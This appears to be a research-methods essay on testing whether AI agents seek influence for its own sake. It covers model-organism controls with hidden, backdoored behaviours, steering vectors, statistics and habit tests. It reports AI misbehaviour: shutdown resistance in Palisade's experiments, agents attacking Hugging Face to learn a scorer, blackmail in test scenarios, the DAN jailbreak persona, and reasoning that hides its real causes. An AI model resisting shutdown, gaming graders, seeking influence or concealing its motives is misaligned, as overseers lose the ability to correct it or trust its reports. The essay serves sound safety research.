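Blaming the control may be correct in that case, but an experimenter who can do so after every failure has no real check on the test. It is better to decide in advance what counts as a good control, as *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) did for 13 models from a public collection called AuditBench. Each model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference between its rate and the original model's had to be above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 models met both criteria.

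*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of models for testing methods of finding hidden behaviours. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, along with smaller Qwen versions, and covers 14 behaviours. Those closest to influence-seeking are self-promotion, forming emotional bonds with users and secret loyalty to a country. A self-promoting model could be useful for a first trial of the ticket test, but it has learned to praise itself in conversation, which is different from gathering followers who will vote for its proposals.

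The training method also affected how easy the controls in this collection were to catch. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained them all not to confess. An automated investigator found the behaviour much more easily in the models trained on documents. A ticket test that detects one influence-trained copy may therefore miss another that got its motive from a different kind of training, so the experimenter should train copies in at least two ways.

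The models that El and Zou trained on simulated audiences come closer to having the motive, but winning over the audience was always their task. El and Zou released those audiences, so an experimenter could train new versions of the models and keep rewarding them for winning people over when this does not help with the task.

Training can also damage a model so that it no longer works well as a control. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that a trained model should show the behaviour when it is supposed to and not otherwise, keep its general abilities, and write naturally. They re-examined 80 released models with hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. On a scale where the original model scored 100%, these models scored 85.7% for conversation quality and 46.7% for how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining them with a method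 that compares better and worse answers recovered much of the loss.

On the ticket board, if the influence-trained copy is damaged, it might fail to recruit because it can no longer use commands, or recruit constantly because it repeats its last action. An undamaged copy should therefore sort tickets about as well as the untrained copy when it has no chance to recruit, and collect no more badges than the untrained copy does.

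Wang and colleagues also offer a simple way to make weaker controls. They blend the original model with the trained one:

blended weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

Blending with *q* at 1 gives the trained model, and with *q* at 0 the original. Blending has been used to undo some of the damage from training, but an experimenter could also use it to find the weakest motive that the test can detect. Suppose that on the costly board, copies with *q* at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 recruit in 80%, 30% and 3% of 100 runs, and each collects badges in 2%. The test then clearly detects the motive with *q* at 0.5 but not at 0.25. A new agent that shows no sign of the motive could still have one as weak as that of the copy with *q* at 0.25. *q* is only a rough measure of the motive's strength, because halving *q* need not halve the motive.

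### Instructions and steering vectors

Training several copies of a model is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it for most leading models. The cheapest substitute is to instruct the agent to value followers highly, much as *SysAdmin* told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges. If the agent still recruits no more than before, something is wrong with the board. If it recruits more, the test can detect an agent openly pursuing followers as part of its job. An agent with a weak motive of its own, or a reason to hide it, could behave quite differently.

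A *steering vector* changes the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. The experimenter records the model's average activity on examples of a behaviour and subtracts its average activity on examples without it. The experimenter then adds a multiple of this difference to the model's activity while it works. The prompt stays the same, which is an advantage because the test depends heavily on wording.

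Steering can work for related traits. In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) steered two open models, with eight and nine billion parameters, on several traits, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking. Their method adds steering vectors inside the parts of the network that determine which earlier words the model draws on. It beat the alternatives in 13 of 16 experiments, but they warn that steering too strongly makes the answers worse.

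However, the average effect can hide many failures. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering made the model favour the intended answer less on between 29% and 43% of test questions, and on about half for the behaviours that were hardest to steer. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 behaviours in an older Llama model and found that steering works best when the individual examples point in roughly the same direction inside the model. If they point in many directions, no single vector represents the behaviour well. Increasing the steering strength is not a good solution. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at ordinary strength did not work on about a quarter of prompts, and steering strongly enough to affect them often made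 the text incoherent or off-topic.

Much of this evidence comes from single answers to short questions, whereas a ticket run involves many decisions. A vector that fails on a third of them could produce very erratic behaviour. If a steered agent does not recruit, the vector may have failed rather than the test. A steered agent that recruits while sorting tickets normally and ignoring badges is more useful, because it shows that the board can reveal at least one kind of push towards influence. Steering is therefore a reasonable extra check for open models but a poor replacement for a trained control.

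### What no recruiting in 300 runs rules out

Even a test that passes all these checks can miss rare behaviour. If an agent recruits with probability *p* in each run, the chance that it never recruits in 300 independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time comes from

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an agent recruits no one in 300 runs, its true rate of recruiting could still be as high as about 1%, and at that rate it would recruit in about 1,000 of 100,000 runs. The highest rate still possible after a test with no recruiting is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs.

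In *Instrumental Choices*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each. If we treat those runs as independent, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 1.8% on each model's shortcut rate for those tasks.

Repeating the same prompt adds less information than the number of runs suggests. Suppose the 300 runs use ten wordings, 30 times each, and the agent either recruits often under a wording or never does. The effective sample size is then 10 rather than 300, and the formula gives a limit of about 26%, so roughly a quarter of possible wordings could still lead the agent to recruit. Using 100 wordings three times each would lower the limit to about 3% with the same number of runs, if the agent recruits reliably under the wordings that affect it.

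## What each pattern of uptake shows

Once a board has passed these checks, the experimenter can compare how often the agent recruits followers when they are useless and when they are useful. Each rate can be low or high, which gives four basic patterns.

| Useless followers | Useful followers | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The agent has no interest in followers or points, has overlooked or misunderstood the command, thinks recruiting is against the rules, or suspects a test |
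| Low | High | The agent wants followers only for the points, or has a further interest in them that is too weak to show or that it hides |
| High | High | The agent wants influence for its own sake or for a later purpose, recruits out of habit, is playing a sociable character, thinks graders reward popularity, is confused, or uses every command it finds |
| High | Low | The agent distrusts the bonus or has misread the scoring, or the software has swapped the two versions |

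Low uptake on both boards shows very little. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. The researchers therefore gave their agent standard capability tests before studying its goals.

The second pattern is the most reassuring, because we would expect it from an agent that cares only about its score. However, an agent that suspects a test could produce the same pattern by recruiting only when the prompt gives it an innocent reason to.

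High uptake of useless followers with low uptake of useful ones would be strange. The followers are the same on both boards, so a liking for them can't explain why a bonus would lower uptake. The experimenter should first check the software for faults, then read the transcripts for signs that the agent thought the bonus was a trap.

When uptake is high on both boards, the agent may want influence for its own sake, but there are at least six rival explanations. The investigations in *Model Incrimination* begin by generating hypotheses, and an experimenter should do the same here before looking at the results. Each explanation then needs a condition that could show whether it is correct.

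### How expiring followers change the reading

Suppose the invented agent can use the side command once per run and loses 0.1 points when it does, and the experimenter runs each version 200 times. The agent recruits a useless follower in 35% of runs and collects a badge in 10%. When a follower adds half a point, the agent recruits one in 90% of runs.

The 90% shows that the agent notices the command and responds to points. The 10% shows roughly how much recruiting to expect from an agent that just uses whatever tools it has. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) has a similar control, a harmless action that the model can take instead of the harmful one. Its experiments also list the tools in two orders, which is worth copying because an agent may favour whichever command comes first.

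The difference between followers and badges is 25 percentage points, with

95% interval = 0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.17 to 0.33

An agent that gives up a tenth of a point for followers that earn it nothing might want influence for its own sake, or it might be prudent and want the followers as insurance, as Branwen argued against Turner. It could also have a hidden aim, such as winning a vote next week on how the board is run. Requiring the agent to give up more points would discourage a prudent agent, but not necessarily one with a strong hidden aim.

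In the expiry condition, followers can vote as before until the board deletes them, and recruiting one still loses the agent 0.1 points. The agent now recruits in only 12% of runs, and the difference from badges is 2 percentage points:

95% interval = 0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ −0.04 to 0.08

This overturns the first reading. An agent that wanted followers for their own sake during the run should have kept recruiting them at about the old rate. Instead, uptake fell by 23 percentage points (interval 15 to 31), so most of the recruiting depended on keeping the followers afterwards. The agent probably wanted them for some later purpose. It may still have a weak interest in influence itself, since the interval for the remaining difference reaches 8 points, but that interest cannot explain most of the original 25 points.

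The deletion notice might also have discouraged the agent for another reason, such as making followers sound worthless. To check this, the experimenter can add an equally long sentence to the ordinary version, stating that the board keeps all followers when the run ends. The badge versions need the same two sentences, so that badges expire whenever followers do.

A harder problem is that expiry also shortens the influence, so an agent that values influence for its own sake might decline it because it is too brief. The experimenter can test for this by keeping the deletion but lengthening the run from 20 tickets to 200. An agent that values having followers should then recruit more because it can have them for longer, while an agent that is saving followers for a later run should still have no reason to recruit.

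The expiry result does not show why the agent wanted followers. It may have been collecting them in case they helped with a later job, which is fairly harmless, or it may have had a hidden plan for next week's vote, which is not. In a further version, the board could keep the followers but tell the agent what its next job will be and that followers cannot help with it. An agent that was only being prudent should then lose interest, whereas one with a plan of its own might go on recruiting.

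### Testing for habit

An agent might recruit followers out of habit, because training often rewarded recruiting, regardless of what followers do now. Psychologists test for such habits with *outcome devaluation*, which means making the result of an action worthless and seeing whether the action continues. Adams and Dickinson first reported this effect in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with illness. A rat that later stops pressing had been pressing to get the food, while one that keeps pressing does so out of habit. The lever delivers no food during this final stage, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing it.

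To distinguish a blind habit of recruiting from a desire for influence on the ticket board, the experimenter has to make followers worthless by announcing that they have lost their votes. An agent that wants influence then has no reason to recruit, but an agent with a blind habit keeps recruiting. Removing the half-point bonus is not enough, because both agents would keep recruiting without it. The board should also hide the follower count, because an agent that wants a high count for status would otherwise keep recruiting too.

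In the invented results, the expiry condition is already evidence against the idea that the agent recruits out of blind habit, because an agent that did so would have ignored the deletion notice and its recruitment rate would have stayed near 35%.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how to run a devaluation test on an AI agent. Researchers would train two copies of the agent to earn a reward, one briefly and the other for a long time. They would then set the reward to zero in a separate phase, or tell the copies that it is now worthless, and test them without feedback.

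If only the copy with long training kept recruiting useless followers, training had probably built a habit, much as Turner predicts. If both copies kept recruiting them equally, they may never have learned what the command achieves, which the experimenter can check by asking them. Schulz and Scheuber caution that an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so its behaviour alone is weak evidence about the cause. They give more weight to tests that switch off the part of the network linking a cue directly to a response, but researchers can run these only if they can find that part.

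Devaluation has been difficult to use even with people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts to create habits through long training. In an earlier experiment that had seemed to succeed, people who had trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day slowed down. Three later studies, including de Wit's, did not find this difference.

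Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many apparent habits in these studies were not habits. Participants did not have to eat the snacks they earned during the test, so a person who felt full might deliberately keep pressing to have food for later. They therefore used money instead of snacks, and devalued one of the two outcomes by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, the length of training again made no difference, and most students adjusted to the new values. Habit-like pressing was more common among those who had misunderstood the change.

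The snack problem closely resembles the one that the expiry condition addresses, because followers who are useless now may also be worth saving for later. An agent that keeps recruiting followers who no longer have votes might expect the votes to return. The experimenter should rule this out before calling the recruiting a habit.

### Changing the character

On a lively message board, an agent may recruit because it is acting like a sociable member. To test this, the experimenter can describe the agent as outgoing in one version, describe it as reserved in another, and give it no personality in a third. The descriptions should not mention duties, because an agent described as a community organiser, for example, could reasonably treat recruiting as part of its job. If the agent recruits in 60% of runs as the outgoing character and 11% as the reserved one, but collects badges in about 10% of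 runs as either, its recruiting depends heavily on the character.

Training can also bring out a character that the prompt does not mention. Schulz and Scheuber describe a model that researchers had rewarded for giving incorrect advice. Its reasoning began to mention characters such as DAN, a persona that people invented to make chatbots drop their safety rules, more often. Schulz and Scheuber suggest testing whether a character explains a trained behaviour by telling a copy of the model without that training to act the character. If the copy does not show the behaviour, the character alone is unlikely to explain it.

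How much a role matters can depend on how much the model reasons before it answers. Migliarini and colleagues had models advise on replacing an AI system, once from each side. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B favoured its own side both times in 76.6% of scenarios, while the version trained to reason did so in 33.2%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the figure fell from 69.8% at the low reasoning setting to 37.9% at the high one. The ticket experimenter should therefore use the same reasoning setting for every character, and choose the one the agent will use in practice.

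If the agent recruits just as often when the prompt describes it as reserved, it is not simply following the description. It could still be playing an ambitious character it learned in training, one that no prompt removes. But it would bring that character to every job, so for most practical purposes that would amount to wanting influence.

### Guesses about the grader

An agent might recruit others because it thinks that whoever grades its work likes popular agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents, coordinating on an unsanctioned message board, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. One agent directed hundreds of others because it was trying to get around a check that the scorer did not make, so an agent that directs others does not necessarily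 want command for its own sake.

The ticket prompt states that followers do not affect points, but an agent may suspect that they matter to the grader anyway. The experimenter can test this with two matched versions of the prompt. In one, the agent is told that a program compares the labels with an answer key and that nobody reads the log. In the other, it is told that a reviewer reads the whole log, although the points still depend only on the labels. If the agent recruits more when someone will read the log, it may be trying to impress the reviewer. If it recruits less, it may be hiding an interest in followers. If the rates are similar, concern about the grader is unlikely to explain the recruiting, provided that the agent believes the prompt.

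### Confusion, and the case of shutdown resistance

Misunderstandings can also look like motives, as with the models that sabotaged a shutdown during Palisade Research's maths problems. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined this result in 2025, they counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. They did 1,000 runs with each of four sets of instructions:

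| What the instructions said about shutdown | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |

Whenever Gemini failed to comply with the second set of instructions, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these runs, it also wrote that it was unsure whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Its apparent motive had changed from staying alive to finishing a job under conflicting instructions.

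The 100% compliance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may obey a clear order that goes against its preferences. One critic argued that Gemini probably saw that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but did not think this was reason enough to override an explicit instruction. Gemini also complied when the shutdown came after the maths. This is stronger evidence, because it did not depend on the clearer instructions, and a model that wanted to survive would have had just as much reason to resist. One of Palisade's researchers later agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks.

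Palisade's clearer instructions reduced shutdown resistance but did not end it. Its paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models' behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, they were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which normally contains a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

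On the ticket board, the experimenter should clear up confusion by giving information rather than orders. A sentence such as "recruiting is optional" corrects an agent that thinks it has to recruit, whereas a ban on recruiting would stop any obedient agent, whether or not it was confused.

An agent may also act without having read the relevant information. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, models reviewed test transcripts for signs of cheating and decided whether to halt the deployment of an AI system. Many models did not read all the transcripts, which explains the high rate of apparent misconduct in that scenario. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* guards against this with action tools that require identifiers found only in the messages containing the facts, so a model cannot take the harmful action without opening those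 messages. The recruit command could similarly require a code that appears next to the rule about followers, and badges could have a similar code.

### What written reasoning can add

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning is a good source of hypotheses. If the invented agent writes "these followers may help next time" before it recruits, the expiry condition is the obvious next test. In the shutdown experiments, Gemini's reasoning suggested that the conflict between instructions caused its behavior, and later versions of the experiments confirmed this.

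However, the written reasoning can leave out what drove the choice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers hinted at a particular answer. Models usually chose that answer and justified it in other ways. They almost never mentioned the hint, although they would often have chosen differently without it. In another example, a model calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16 instead of the correct 13, then used 13 in the next step without mentioning the correction, so the written steps could not have been its full calculation. An agent on the ticket board could likewise recruit because it values influence and explain the decision as routine preparation.

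The opposite error is also possible, because a model may write about a motive that has little effect on what it does. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses research in which models blackmailed people in test scenarios, and sentences about self-preservation in their reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they did so. The article also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats test scenarios as puzzles, or as simulations in which it should play along. Ambitious reasoning on the ticket board might therefore show only that the agent thinks it is in a game.

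Asking a model to explain its actions afterwards is even less reliable. In the discussion of *Why did my model do that?*, one of the investigators imagined giving OpenAI's o3 another model's transcript and telling it that the transcript was its own. If o3 then produced deceptive reasoning, that would be no evidence of why it had acted as it did in its own runs. Innocent explanations, such as confusion, need testing too. The investigator said confusion was consistent with all their evidence about o3, but admitted that the case for it was "far from conclusive".

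A better way to use written reasoning is to turn it into a prediction. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test explanations by editing the prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Gemma, an open model from Google, misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. The suspected cause was that the code's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

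Karvonen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the written reasoning. They then gave another model three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Its predictions were no better than with the transcript alone.

If the invented agent writes that followers may help next time, it should recruit less when followers expire. It does recruit less, so the test would support its stated reason. If it had given the same reason but still recruited in 35% of runs with expiring followers, that reason would have been wrong or at least incomplete.

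### What could still explain the recruiting

Suppose instead that the agent had recruited expiring followers in 33% of runs and collected badges in 10%. Suppose also that its recruiting hardly changed with its character, the grader or clearer rules, and fell to the badge rate only when followers lost their votes. Only two explanations would then fit well on their own. The agent could want influence for its own sake, or it could have a purpose that reaches beyond the run. Several weaker causes could also combine to produce these results, such as a slight habit in some runs and a misunderstanding in others.

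Passing several checks is weaker evidence if the agent could have passed them all for the same reason. Suppose that the 33% is eight times as likely if the agent wants influence for its own sake as if it is saving followers for later. If the two explanations were equally plausible beforehand, the odds are now 8 to 1 in favour of the first. A second, equally informative and independent check would make them 64 to 1. But an agent that is saving followers and does not believe what the prompt tells it about them might pass both checks for that reason, in which case the second would add very little evidence.

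Even an agent that believes the deletion notice could use followers to pursue a goal beyond the run, because a run can have effects after the followers are gone. The run's log may become training data for later models, and other agents may remember a discussion that the followers steered. An agent that wanted to spread an idea, for example, could benefit from followers who disappear within the hour. Experimenters can block the effects they think of, but they cannot be sure they have thought of them all.
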